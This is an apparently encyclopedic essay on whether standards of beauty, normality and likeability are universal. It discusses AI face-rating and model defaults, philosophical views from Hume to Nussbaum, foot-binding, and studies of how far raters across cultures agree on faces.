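# Standards of beauty, normality and likeability across cultures, and what AI assistants should say about them

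## What is being asked when someone asks an AI to judge a person

People use standards of beauty, normality and likeability to judge one another's looks, conduct and company. Psychologists have studied judgments of faces since the 1970s, anthropologists and sociologists have described rules of conduct for longer, and philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether any such standard could be right for everyone. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer requests in ordinary language, now produce these judgments too.

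Demand is considerable. Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, count several dozen apps and websites that claim to evaluate a user's looks, some with more than seven million downloads. (Most of these researchers work for Qoves, a company that sells beauty advice.) The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) describes services that compare users' scores live and pick a winner, while viewers mock the low scorers. Other people simply put the question to a general chatbot. Typical requests look like these:

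- "Rate my face from 1 to 10."
- "Describe a beautiful woman."
- "Is it normal to eat alone every day?"

All of them look like plain requests for information, and all of them are ambiguous in the same way.

### Three readings of one request

A user who asks an AI to rate a photo of her face may want to know what number other people would give it on average. The answer is a descriptive claim, a claim about what people do or like, and anyone could check it by showing the photo to enough people. Or she may want to know whether she really is beautiful, with other people's opinions counting at most as evidence. The answer to that is an evaluative claim, a claim about what is good or ought to be so. Or she may want advice, because the number will help her decide about a haircut, an operation or a profile picture.

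People do ask in all these ways. Al-Sibai's *Women With Body Image Issues Are Asking ChatGPT Something Terrible* quotes the opinion that ChatGPT offers "a level of objectivity you can't get in real life", which praises it for giving a correct answer rather than for accurately reporting what most people think. Republic World's *AI Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes users who want the harsh truth about their looks and then ask how to become more desirable.

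| Request | What some group thinks or does | What is correct | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate my face | What would these raters give the photo? | Is this a beautiful face? | Should I change anything, or pick another photo? |
| Describe a beautiful woman | What would most people here picture? | What does beauty consist in? | How should I draw my heroine? |
| Is it normal to eat alone every day? | How many people do it, and do others mind? | Is anything wrong with it? | Should I look for company? |

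The answers along a row can differ without contradiction. A panel of strangers might give a scarred face an average rating of 4. The woman with the scar might think the panel is wrong about beauty, and she might have no reason to do anything about the rating or her disagreement with it. Advice also depends on what the asker wants, which can't be learned from a survey or a theory of beauty. Someone who eats alone because lunch is her only time to read needs different advice from someone who eats alone because nobody invites her.

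The word "normal" makes the readings unusually hard to separate. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, ask whether a normal amount of television per day is the most common amount, or something lower because the most common amount is too much. They argue that people's idea of what is normal mixes what they think is average with what they think is ideal. If the solitary eater is told only "yes, that's normal", she therefore can't tell whether this means that many people do the same or that there is nothing wrong with it.

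### Whose opinion, and compared with whom

Even on the descriptive reading, a score means little without a named reference population, the group whose opinions or behaviour a rating or a claim of normality describes. Sometimes this group is small. FaceAnalysis' *Free AI Face Analysis Test & Face Score*, a website that scores photos from 1 to 10, uses a model trained on thousands of photos that 60 people had rated. A score of 8.0 from the site estimates how those 60 people would rate the picture. The company tells users not to treat the score as an objective measure of a person, but it also promises "a more objective score" to anyone who uploads several photos. "Objective" here can only mean that several photos give a steadier estimate of those 60 people's taste.

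The right answer may depend on the population. Grandas and colleagues contrast Americans, who favour straight, square teeth, with the Aka of Central Africa. Many Aka shave their teeth to points, and square teeth count against a suitor. A description of a beautiful woman's smile that was accurate in Ohio would therefore be wrong in an Aka camp.

A rating also depends on who the person is compared with. Bear and Knobe point out that a large beetle and a large planet are very different sizes, and "attractive" seems to work the same way. The same judges might give a sixty-year-old man a 7 among men his age and a 4 among film actors. "Rate my face" specifies neither the judges nor the comparison group.

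A standard is a rule or measure for judging a person's looks or conduct as better or worse, so it does more than record what people are like. *Comparing Growth Chart Methodologies*, a page from the CDC, the US public-health agency, shows the difference with two sets of growth charts for small children. The CDC's own charts are a reference. They record how American children grew between 1963 and 1994, and the agency says they do not imply that this growth was healthy. The World Health Organization's charts are a standard, because they describe how infants should grow in good conditions. The WHO's researchers also measured real children, 903 of them, but they excluded, among others, those whose mothers smoked in pregnancy or breastfed for less than a year. They therefore chose which children to measure partly by judging what is good for babies. The same child can sit at different points on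 the two charts even if neither chart contains an error.

A face score based on ratings from whoever happened to rate the photos is a reference in this sense, and users who read it as a standard add the evaluation themselves.

For conduct, the matching term is social norm, a group's shared view of what behaviour is acceptable in a given situation. Williams and Gibbs, in *Norms*, distinguish this from a statistical average of what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of toothbrushing, which many people do every morning, but not because they expect others to, so it is a collective habit rather than a norm. A norm can also persist when people avoid following it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving Ik hunters went out alone to avoid sharing their catch, which makes sense only if they still felt bound by a rule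 of sharing. Eating alone may be mere habit in an office where everyone lunches at a desk, but in an office where colleagues take it as a snub, there is a norm against it, even if half the staff break it.

A beauty ideal is a picture of how one ought to look, which people feel they succeed or fail in meeting. Someone who admires red hair has a preference, but if she also feels that her own brown hair is a failure, she has an ideal as well.

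### Shared, rooted in biology, correct

Someone who calls a standard "universal" may mean that people nearly everywhere hold it. Or they may mean that it has biological roots, for example that natural selection favoured ancestors who were drawn to healthy-looking mates, or that it is correct, so that anyone who rejected it would be mistaken. Only a standard that is correct for everyone is universal in the strict sense, and evidence that a standard is widespread or has biological roots does not by itself show that it is correct.

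People could share a taste because they grew up with the same films, so a popular taste is not necessarily an evolved one. Grandas and colleagues infer from agreement among raters that much of a face's attractiveness lies in the face rather than in the perceiver's mind, but raters with similar minds or upbringings would also agree. Biology can also produce disagreement. The same researchers mention the hypothesis that tastes for thinner or fuller faces follow the local food supply. If so, one evolved disposition would produce different standards in different places.

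Philosophers have written most about the step from biology to correctness, mainly in connection with morals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates morality in the empirical sense, the judgments and feelings that scientists try to explain, from morality in the normative sense, which is how we ought to live. If humans evolved a tendency to favour their own group over outsiders, that would help explain why people do it, but it would not settle whether someone should hire a cousin over a stranger. Likewise, if a liking for youthful faces evolved, that would not settle whether an employer should act on it when choosing a receptionist.

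The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes descriptive relativism, the factual thesis that societies disagree deeply and widely about morals, from metaethical relativism, the thesis that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a group. Defenders of the metaethical thesis usually start from the factual one, but disagreement alone does not establish their view, so they also need the premise that reason cannot always settle the disagreements. An argument from disagreement about beauty to relativism about beauty would need a similar premise.

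In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that there is a true standard of beauty, though he is often credited with the view that there is nothing to settle. Grandas and colleagues open their paper with his line "each mind perceives a different beauty", but Hume is reporting somebody else's position there. A paragraph later he starts to qualify it, saying that ranking the poet John Ogilby with Milton is as extravagant as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. He then tries to connect all three claims: certain things please people widely and for centuries; they do so because of how the human mind is built; and the mind in its sound state supplies the true standard. He compares an unsound mind to a man with a fever, who cannot judge flavours. A critic can deny each link between the claims, so they need separate names.

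### How a model arrives at a judgment

Companies do not publish the training details of their commercial assistants, so outsiders rely on research into open models for an approximation. Training a multimodal model, one that takes images as well as text, starts with pairs of images and captions from the web, typically hundreds of millions to several billion. Each image and each caption is turned into a list of numbers, and the model is adjusted so that an image's numbers move closer to those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, made this method popular. The numbers for a new photo of a face then end up close to those for words that accompanied similar faces online, which might be "actress", "bride" or "gorgeous", even if nobody has rated any face as attractive or plain.

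In PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, the psychologist Robin Kramer called it logical to predict that a chatbot with such training would judge faces somewhat as people do, but added that someone still had to test it. The training data give reason for caution. A consensus rating averages many people's ratings of one face, whereas a model's rating, according to Grandas and colleagues, reflects an average over the descriptions in its training data. Those descriptions lean towards English text and towards stock and celebrity pictures, and photo agencies have far more reason to tag a smiling sitter "beautiful" than to tag anyone "plain".

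A language model can judge behaviour without pictures. It learns by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, which can include etiquette guides, advice columns and forum threads that begin "Is it normal to...", and it can then continue a new passage of the same kind. It learns how people write about eating alone, for example, which may differ a good deal from how often people do it, since those who are content to eat alone have little reason to post about it.

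Developers then train the model on people's preferences among answers, usually through a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators compare alternative replies to the same request, and further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. This affects both tone and content. If evaluators prefer "a solid 7, with lovely eyes" to a curt "4", the model's scores will move towards 7, whatever the captions suggested. Grandas and colleagues suggest that a model's scores may reflect human preferences about how to rate as well as preferences about faces.

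A general assistant's score therefore mixes the habits of caption writers and forum writers with evaluators' sense of tact. We can at least count the raters behind FaceAnalysis, but nobody can list the people who influenced an assistant's score of 7.

### Why there is always a default

A default is the text or image a model produces when the request names no culture, group or standard. Every model has defaults, because an answer has to include details that a request can leave out. A picture of "a beautiful woman", for example, has to give her a skin colour and an age, even if the request mentions neither.

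Some algebra makes the point for text. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, write down how an assistant ideally would answer a user of uncertain background:

$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_{B} P(y \mid X, B)\, P(B \mid X)$$

Here *y* is an answer, *X* is the conversation so far and *B* is a background the user might have. The assistant works out how suitable the answer would be for each background, weights each result by how likely that background is given the conversation, and adds the results. When the conversation holds no clues about the user's background, the weights come from the model's prior, the probabilities it had before the conversation.

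Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only two societies. "Yes, that's normal" is the right answer for 90% of askers in the first and 30% in the second, and the model puts 80% of its weight on the first. The probability it gives to "yes" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A model that always gives the most likely answer will say yes to everyone, including the 70% of askers in the second society for whom the right answer is no.

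Giving every country equal weight would not make the prior neutral, because it would count Iceland as much as India. Weighting by population or by where the assistant's users live are other choices, with different results. A model that declines to answer or asks "in which country?" also has a default, since that is what it does when the request leaves the matter open. Whether it responds to "rate my face" with a number or with skincare tips likewise depends on which interpretation it chooses.

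Defaults can also appear when nobody has asked for a judgment. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) asked for a dog and also got an "improved" face.

Researchers can measure which culture a model's default most resembles. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) and *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) point to the United States, while *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) reports a less consistent pattern. A user can narrow the default somewhat by naming a place. But "a beautiful woman in Nigeria" still leaves open her age, her build, the decade, and whether the taste is her grandmother's or a Lagos casting agent's, and the model will fill in each from its prior.

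## Whether there can be a universal standard for judging people

Developers could choose an assistant's default easily if one standard of beauty or conduct were correct for everyone. Many people doubt that any such standard exists, usually because standards vary so much from place to place. Their reasoning, the argument from variation, runs like this:

1. Cultures differ in the standards by which they judge people.
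2. The differences go to the root. They do not come from applying one shared principle in different circumstances.
3. No neutral ground decides between the standards.
4. Therefore no standard is correct for everyone.

### How deep the differences go

An obvious objection to the first premise is that people agree more than travellers' tales suggest, and measurements support this for faces. Hume replied that people differ about taste even more than they appear to, because words of praise make them sound unanimous. Everyone who speaks English approves of "elegance" and disapproves of "affectation", because the judgment is part of each word's meaning. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both praise prudence, but Homer's prudent Ulysses often lies for no advantage, while Fénelon's hero, Ulysses' son, risks his life to avoid the smallest untruth. A survey in which every nation valued "kindness"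 would therefore prove little. Hume's reply doesn't explain agreement in ratings of photographs, because raters who pick out the same faces agree about particular cases and not merely about a word.

A critic of the second premise can reply that the same principle often leads to different practices. In *Interlude*, a 1972 chapter on relativism, the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagines missionaries who mistook the husbands in a polygamous society for bigamists like those at home. The husbands had more than one wife, but unlike a bigamist at home, they weren't deceiving anyone. Perhaps pointed teeth among the Aka and straight teeth in Ohio also follow from one principle, such as "groom yourself as your neighbours do". But a principle this general gives no basis for deciding which teeth are better.

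Some relativists go further. In *Relativism*, Lukes (2012) describes the temptation to think that if a society's way of life shapes even what its members perceive, its moral and aesthetic principles must be as relative as its knowledge. In *Non-Relative Virtues*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1987) accepts that upbringing affects perception. She also accepts that the ancient Greeks, who classed sexual desire with hunger and thirst and cared little about the sex of the partner, did not experience desire quite as we do. But she denies that all ways of seeing the world are therefore equally good, and she thinks relativists understate how much people recognise in one another. For example, Sophocles' *Antigone* still moves modern audiences, even though they find its ideas of death and womanhood strange. All ways of judging teeth could easily be equally good even if some ways of judging justice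 are better than others.

### Hume's judges

Hume's 1757 essay contains both an argument for the third premise, which he attributes to a sceptic, and an answer to it. The sceptic's argument is that feelings, unlike opinions, cannot be false because they refer to nothing beyond themselves. On this view, a thousand people who respond differently to the same object can all be right, and looking for its real beauty is as pointless as looking for the real sweetness of a food that tastes sweet to one person and bitter to another.

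Hume answers that some people notice more than others. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until somebody empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong. Hume thinks a good judge of art has this delicacy of perception, along with strong sense, practice, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. The joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. Hume admits that they are rare and hard to identify. But he argues that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact, so people can produce evidence about it, which they can't do for a bare feeling.

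Hume was writing mainly about literature, and it is hard to say what would play the part of the key when judging a face. A portrait painter may notice an asymmetry that everyone else has missed, and others can check it with a ruler, but that doesn't settle whether the asymmetry spoils the face. Freedom from prejudice is also harder to achieve than Hume implies. The website Theories of Race reproduces a passage from 1764 in which the German philosopher Immanuel Kant describes how various peoples respond to beauty. His estimate of black people is extremely harsh, and it seems to draw on a footnote by Hume. By Hume's own test, this disqualifies both men as judges of those peoples. That doesn't refute the test, but it raises doubts about who would pass it.

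According to Hume, even good judges will differ because of their temperament and the customs of their age and country, and neither is anyone's fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Hume adds that we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, because their disposition matches ours, so he would presumably treat many disagreements about who is likeable as blameless too. As an example of custom, his contemporaries had to make an effort to accept ancient poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring. He says we won't find a standard that settles differences with either of these causes.

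Hume limits this tolerance. In his view, nobody should think less of an ancestor's portrait because the sitter wears a ruff, but a poem that describes cruelty without disapproval is worse for it, whatever people thought at the time. He therefore accepts the third premise for some disagreements and rejects it for others.

### Why agreement does not establish correctness

Believers in a universal standard often argue from agreement. People who have little else in common like the same faces, they say, and the best explanation is that they are all responding to real beauty, so the standard behind their liking is correct for everyone. Even if people do agree this widely, that explanation is doubtful, because shared liking can have other causes. People nearly everywhere like sugar because of how human tongues and brains work, and nobody concludes that someone who dislikes sweets is mistaken.

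In his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant argues that someone who calls a rose beautiful claims that others ought to agree, while someone who finds a food pleasant is content to speak only for himself, even when nearly everyone shares his taste. However many people agree that something is beautiful, their agreement can't justify the "ought", because it shows only what they feel. Kant accepts agreement among all peoples and periods as weak evidence that a taste has roots common to all humans, but common roots would not justify the "ought" either.

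Hume gives the best defence of the argument from agreement when he appeals to the mind in its sound state. We call the colour that an object has in daylight, to a healthy eye, its true colour, even if colour exists only in the senses. Similarly, wide agreement among healthy minds could give us our idea of perfect beauty. But a standard for judging people has to do more than settle how we use the word "beautiful". Even if the whole world, not just one panel, gave the woman with the scar a 4, she could still ask why she should share that reaction. The comparison also needs a test of a healthy mind other than agreement with the majority, and nobody has such a test for taste in faces, as eye doctors do for colour vision.

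Kant also had a theory of why peoples would disagree about the human figure. In section 17 he supposes that someone has seen a thousand grown men. The imagination overlays their images, and the region where most of them overlap gives the average size. He says that adding up the thousand heights and dividing by a thousand would give the same result. Doing this for the head, the nose and so on produces what he calls the "normal idea" of a man. If men average 165 cm in one country and 175 cm in another (invented figures), a man of 170 cm will look tall in the first and short in the second, and neither country is wrong. Kant concludes that Europeans and Chinese people must have different normal ideas of human beauty.

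Kant distinguished this average from beauty. He thought a figure that matches the average is merely correct, in that nothing about it is wrong. His "ideal of beauty" is the visible expression of moral qualities such as goodness of heart, purity and strength. Because he held that morality binds everyone, this ideal could be universal, unlike the average.

There are two difficulties with using Kant's ideal of beauty as a universal standard. Kant concedes that judging by the ideal is no longer purely a judgment of taste. Local custom can also enter the ideal through the idea of what a human being should look like. Kant remarks that one could decorate a figure with spirals, as New Zealanders do in their tattooing, if only it were not a human figure. But Māori facial tattoos showed descent and rank, so for Māori the human face was the right place for them.

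### Disagreement without a mistake

The argument from variation also has a gap between its third premise and its conclusion. Even if nothing could ever decide between two standards, one of them might still be correct. Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* examines this possibility with an example about two film stars. Bob believes that Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling, and Paul believes that she wasn't. Both have seen the films and thought it over. Most people would say that neither has made a mistake, but a short proof seems to rule this out. Let *p* be the claim that Kelly was prettier.

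- If *p*, then Paul believes something untrue.
- If not *p*, then Bob believes something untrue.
- It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
- So either Bob or Paul has made a mistake.

A realist accepts the proof and says that one of the men is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this doesn't explain why we treat the dispute so differently from one about how many chairs are in the room, where people who disagree go back and count.

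Another response is that Bob and Paul do not really disagree, because each is only reporting his own preference. Kölbel argues against this with the example of someone who thinks on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, looks at more paintings on Tuesday, and decides on Wednesday that Monday's opinion was false. Her correction makes sense, but it wouldn't if "Matisse is better" had meant only "I prefer Matisse", because she did prefer Matisse on Monday.

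Kölbel's own solution changes the third line of the proof. He proposes that a mistake is believing something that is not true *from one's own perspective*, and that *p* can be true from Bob's perspective and untrue from Paul's. Bob can still be mistaken. If he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, another look at her photograph may show him that his belief was untrue from his own perspective.

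Other philosophers think that he gives up too much. Baker, in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, argues that we can admit faultless disagreements about beauty without accepting relativism, and that relativists themselves have trouble explaining all the ways people treat such disputes. *Disagreement about Taste* defends contextualism, the view that what a person claims by calling something tasty or pretty depends on the context. Philosophers therefore still dispute whether an undecidable disagreement, even one about prettiness, shows that there is no correct standard. But on any of these theories, Bob may have nothing left to show Paul once both men know the films well.

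### Respecting every culture's rules

In *Anthropology and the Abnormal*, the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict (1934) uses variation in conduct mainly to argue that societies define what is abnormal. Morality, she writes, is "a convenient term for socially approved habits". Just as a language uses only a few of the sounds a human mouth can make, she argues, each society selects a few of the possible ways to behave, with no more reasoning behind the choice. Elsewhere, in a passage Lukes quotes, she calls cultures "equally valid patterns of life".

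One of Benedict's own cases shows how much this covers. Among the Kwakiutl, on the Pacific coast of North America, a chief's sister and niece never came back from a trip. The chief gathered a war party, which killed seven men and two children in their sleep. The Kwakiutl did not try to connect such victims with the death they were mourning, and the warriors felt good afterwards. Benedict allows that all humans may share a small core of right and wrong, but does not say what is in it.

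Many people conclude that we should respect every culture's standards, a view Williams thinks is self-contradictory. Its holders say that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", that a practice is right for a society if it helps the society to function, and that it is therefore wrong for one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. The last claim is a rule for all societies, which the first claim rules out. A relativist can instead say that non-interference is right for *our* society, but that is true only if tolerance helps our society to function. By the same test, conquest would be right for an empire that functions better by conquering.

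Someone could keep Benedict's account of morality and drop the call for tolerance. Williams's charge of inconsistency does not apply to that position, but the position gives nobody a reason to be tolerant. *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Sodoma, 2021) describes a different problem with it. Relativists start from moral disagreements between communities, but if each community is talking only about what is right by its own standards, it is hard to explain how they disagree at all.

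Williams also asks what counts as a society. If its values define it, it can't survive without them by definition. But if a society is simply the people in it, it can often survive losing its values, just as Welsh people would survive if they forgot Welsh.

Williams considers "When in Rome, do as the Romans do" at best a principle of etiquette. A guest can take off her shoes at the door without believing that wearing shoes indoors is wrong anywhere else. But people do not lose their serious moral reactions when they enter another society. The soldiers of the Spanish conqueror Cortez were horrified when they came upon the Aztecs' sacrificial temples. Williams thinks it absurd to call their horror parochial, because it showed that they saw the Aztecs as fellow men, though he does not think it justified what they did next. He did accept a limited form of relativism. *Bernard Williams on the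 History of Ethical Views and Practices* discusses his later "relativism of distance", which he applied only to fairly large systems of belief. For instance, we may see little point in approving or condemning the whole way of life of a Bronze Age chief, since nobody could adopt it now.

Nussbaum tries to show how a standard of conduct could hold for everyone and still leave room for local custom. Following Aristotle, she begins with areas of life in which everyone has to make choices, such as facing death, managing appetites, sharing scarce goods and living with other people. She defines a virtue as whatever it takes to choose well in one of these areas. Cultures can disagree about what that is and still be discussing the same virtue, just as people who credited Zeus with thunder and scientists who later explained it were talking about the same noise in the clouds. Greek pride and Christian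 humility, for example, are rival answers to the question of how a person should regard her own worth.

Critics can reply that a shared question may have no single right answer. Nussbaum concedes that several answers may survive debate, and that one good answer can take many local forms. Friends in modern England and in ancient Athens visit each other by different customs, and both can be good friends. But debate can eliminate bad answers. Her example is a law in the Greek city of Cyme, which convicted a man of murder if the prosecutor produced enough of his own relatives as witnesses. The method can also be used to criticise the people who devised it, as *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* does with Aristotle's account of friendship.

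A more radical objection is that the experiences themselves differ. The Stoics claimed that babies learn to see even pain as bad, from adults who rush to comfort them when they cry. Nussbaum finds this highly implausible and treats the recoil from bodily pain as common to all humans, however differently they talk about it. She doesn't give beauty the same role. She notes that Aristotle recognised no virtue concerned with looking at pleasing sights, because virtues belong where choice is both unavoidable and difficult. We can use her method to criticise how people treat someone they find plain, but not to rank faces by beauty.

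### Foot-binding

For roughly a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. The mother or another older woman usually began when the girl was between about four and eight. She folded the smaller toes under the sole and bandaged the foot so tightly that over time the bones broke and the arch bent. Binding was extremely painful, often caused infections, and left many women with lifelong difficulty walking. The most admired feet were about three inches long.

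An admirer of bound feet and a foreign visitor who finds them ugly disagree about taste. Hume could attribute this to the customs of their countries, and Kölbel could say that each is right from his own perspective. But even if tiny feet really were beautiful, that would not settle whether anyone may break a child's foot to produce one. The visitor's distaste is no argument against the practice either, since the girl would have been in just as much pain if he had liked the result.

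Some Chinese people objected to footbinding, though a relativist about conduct might argue that it was right for China because Chinese society approved of it. In the thirteenth century, the scholar Che Ruoshui complained that small children who had done nothing wrong were suffering endless pain, and asked what the use of it was. His complaint fits Nussbaum's remark that the standards for criticising a practice often come from inside the society that has it.

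Many women were proud of their bound feet and went on to bind their daughters', which makes the practice harder to judge. Nussbaum prefers to start from the body rather than from what people say they want, because people who have long gone without something may stop wanting it. On this approach, a crippled foot is a harm even if the woman never complains. But an outsider can use the same reasoning to overrule any woman whose choices he dislikes, including an adult who chooses a painful tattoo. The case against foot-binding doesn't require overruling an adult's choices about her own body, because a five-year-old could not consent.

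A mother who bound her daughter's feet did not necessarily find small feet beautiful or overlook the pain. She may have judged, correctly, that a girl with natural feet would struggle to find a good husband. In the late nineteenth century, reformers addressed this problem by forming societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise made refusing less harmful to a daughter's marriage prospects, without people first having to agree on whether small feet were pretty. Within a few decades the practice had largely died out.

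### Taste, manners and harm

The argument from variation is most persuasive about taste. Hume's tests can rule out a careless or prejudiced judgment of a face, and Kölbel can explain how two careful judgments may conflict without either being wrong, but neither gives a ranking that everyone must accept. Kant comes closest to claiming that there is one, but he leaves open whether people have the shared sense of beauty it would depend on.

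Local custom largely settles which manners are correct, because a gesture is rude only where people take it as rude. Benedict's account fits manners well, and so does the maxim about Rome. Nussbaum could add that customs of greeting or visiting serve a need for company that people have everywhere, so a custom can serve that need badly.

Benedict's account is weakest on harm, since the warriors' approval did nothing for the people they killed. A standard under which pain, hunger and injury are bad for anyone has the best claim to be universal. It doesn't settle how much pain an adult may accept for the sake of her looks, or what a parent should do when sparing a child one harm exposes her to another. Many real questions also mix the three kinds. A bride who asks whether she should starve herself for a month to look right at her wedding is asking about her family's taste, what guests expect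 of a bride, and her health, and only the question about her health has much the same answer everywhere.

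## How far people agree about beauty

The argument from variation begins with the premise that cultures differ in their standards. Researchers can test this premise for faces by asking people to score a set of photographs, often from 1 to 7, and working out how closely their scores correspond. The usual measure is a correlation, written *r*, which is close to 1 if two people's scores rise and fall together and 0 if one person's scores are no help in guessing the other's. It isn't affected by how generous each person is overall, so two people's scores correlate perfectly even if one of them scores every face exactly two points lower than the other.

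The best-known evidence of agreement comes from Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues (2000), in *Maxims or Myths of Beauty*. They started with more than 1,800 articles, the oldest from 1932, and extracted 919 results, some about agreement and others about how attractive people are treated. They concluded that raters agree about who is attractive, both within and across cultures. This is evidence against the theory that people learn their standards from their own society, which predicted agreement within cultures but not between them.

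In 2015 a team led by the psychologists Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer estimated that about half of any one person's taste agrees with other people's and half differs, Medical News Today reported. More than 35,000 people visited the team's online test. The estimate is compatible with the seemingly different finding by Langlois and colleagues, because they mostly measured how reliable a panel's ratings are, while Germine and Wilmer's team studied individuals.

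### Why panels agree more than people do

Suppose that any two people's ratings correlate at 0.35. If we average the scores of several people, their individual quirks partly cancel out, while whatever they have in common remains. The reliability of the average of *k* raters is

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the expected correlation between the averages of two same-sized panels from the same population. With *r* = 0.35, it is 0.73 for panels of five and 0.93 for panels of 25. A single rater's scores correlate with the true consensus, the average of an unlimited number of raters, at only about 0.59, the square root of *r*.

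These figures can also be expressed as choices between two faces picked at random. If scores follow a bell curve, two individuals will prefer the same face about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing. One individual will agree with the true consensus about 70% of the time, and two panels of 25 will agree with each other about 88% of the time. A newspaper could therefore use the same ratings to report that people agree about beauty or that they disagree, depending on whether it compared panels or individuals.

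Average ratings can be highly reliable even when people agree little. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, rate 100 male faces and 100 abstract paintings. Two women's ratings of the paintings correlated at only about 0.2, yet the reliability of the averages was 0.92, which is what the formula gives for a group of 47. For faces, the correlation was about 0.5 and the reliability was above 0.98. The reliabilities alone would suggest that people agree about abstract art nearly as much as about faces.

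### Shared taste and private taste

Two people can score the same face differently because their tastes differ or because one of them was tired. To separate taste from such noise, the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp (2006) had people rate the same faces twice. Suppose most people give a face a 4 and Anna gives it a 6. If she gives it a 6 again a week later, the extra points are probably private taste, the stable part of ratings particular to one rater. If she gives it a 4 the second time, the extra points were probably noise. Shared taste is the part of ratings that raters have in common.

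Hönekopp's method measures how much of the variation in scores comes from each of these and then calculates what proportion of stable taste is private:

$$b = \frac{\text{private}}{\text{private} + \text{shared}}$$

He found that *b* was about a half for faces. In Vienna, Leder and colleagues found that it was 0.36 for faces (0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179)) and 0.74 for abstract paintings. When they counted how high a rater's scores were overall as part of her taste, the figure for faces rose to 0.44.

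Suppose the correlation of 0.35 arises because 35% of the variation in people's scores is shared taste, while another 35% is private taste and 30% is noise. These figures are invented, but they are close to Hönekopp's even split. Anna's scores would then correlate at 0.59 with the true consensus and at 0.70 with her own scores from a week earlier. Her past scores would therefore be a better guide to which faces she will like than the opinion of the whole population.

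The split is not always even. According to the review *Facial attractiveness*, private taste matters more when the judges are a mixed group or the faces resemble one another, as those of beauty contestants do. If every face in a set would get a consensus rating of about 6, there is little difference between the faces for raters to agree on. Leder and colleagues avoided this by taking half their faces from the upper half of an earlier group's ratings and half from the lower.

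Some of the women were asked to ignore their own taste and rate each face as other people would. The private share fell to 0.27, so these women still disagreed about what other people like. They also gave higher scores, averaging 3.79 compared with 2.97 from the women who gave their own opinion, which suggests that people think others are less critical than they are themselves.

Germine and Wilmer's team looked for the source of private taste by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share fewer genes. According to Psychologie Aktuell's *Is beauty really in the eye of the beholder*, they traced it mostly to experience, but not to the experiences that children in one family share. Germine suggested that friends, peers and the media each person sees may matter more. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, relatives were only slightly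 more alike than strangers in which images they preferred, but genes had a substantial effect on how typical a person's taste was. These findings are compatible because two people can both have unusual taste without liking the same faces.

Family and friends agree more than strangers do, according to an experiment by Bronstad and Russell reported in Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008). This is slightly at odds with the twin result. Perhaps people who spend time together see the same faces, or they became friends partly because they had similar tastes.

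### Comparing countries

Researchers comparing countries nearly always correlate one panel's average ratings with another's. Averaging removes most of the effect of private taste, so two panels from the same population would correlate at 0.9 or more. A correlation of 0.6 between countries therefore means a real difference in taste, although many articles describe it as strong agreement.

Most of the studies that Langlois and colleagues had combined compared ethnic groups living in the same country. For a stricter test, Coetzee, Greeff and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Cultural Agreement in Facial Attractiveness Preferences*, recruited 226 raters among white students at St Andrews in Scotland and black students at Pretoria in South Africa. The raters judged the faces of 83 white Scottish and 96 black South African students. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.62 overall, but at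 0.75 for the Scottish faces and 0.49 for the South African faces.

Coetzee and colleagues think familiarity explains the difference. More than half the students on the Pretoria campus are of European descent, while only about 2% of those at St Andrews are African, so both groups knew Scottish faces well but only the South Africans knew African faces well. In a second experiment, the researchers measured skin colour and facial shape in the African photographs. When judging African women, the South African raters relied more on colour and the Scottish raters more on shape.

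Age may divide people as much as nationality. Sano and Kawabata (2025), in *Cultural and Gender Influences on Facial Attractiveness*, asked 173 Japanese and 270 American adults to rate Asian, Black, White and Latino faces from an American collection. The two countries' average ratings correlated at 0.47, and within Japan, the ratings of people under 40 and over 40 correlated at 0.50.

| Panels compared | Faces | Correlation of averages | Source |
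|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish and South African students | 83 Scottish | 0.75 | Coetzee and colleagues |
| Scottish and South African students | 96 South African | 0.49 | Coetzee and colleagues |
| Japanese and American adults | 160 from the US | 0.47 | Sano and Kawabata |
| Japanese adults under and over 40 | 400 from the US | 0.50 | Sano and Kawabata |
| Japanese men and women | 400 from the US | 0.61 | Sano and Kawabata |
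| Men and women, both countries together | 160 from the US | 0.83 | Sano and Kawabata |

The Japanese figures may make disagreement look larger than it is. In the comparison with Americans, most Japanese averages were within a few tenths of a point of one another on the seven-point scale, so small random errors could easily change how the faces ranked.

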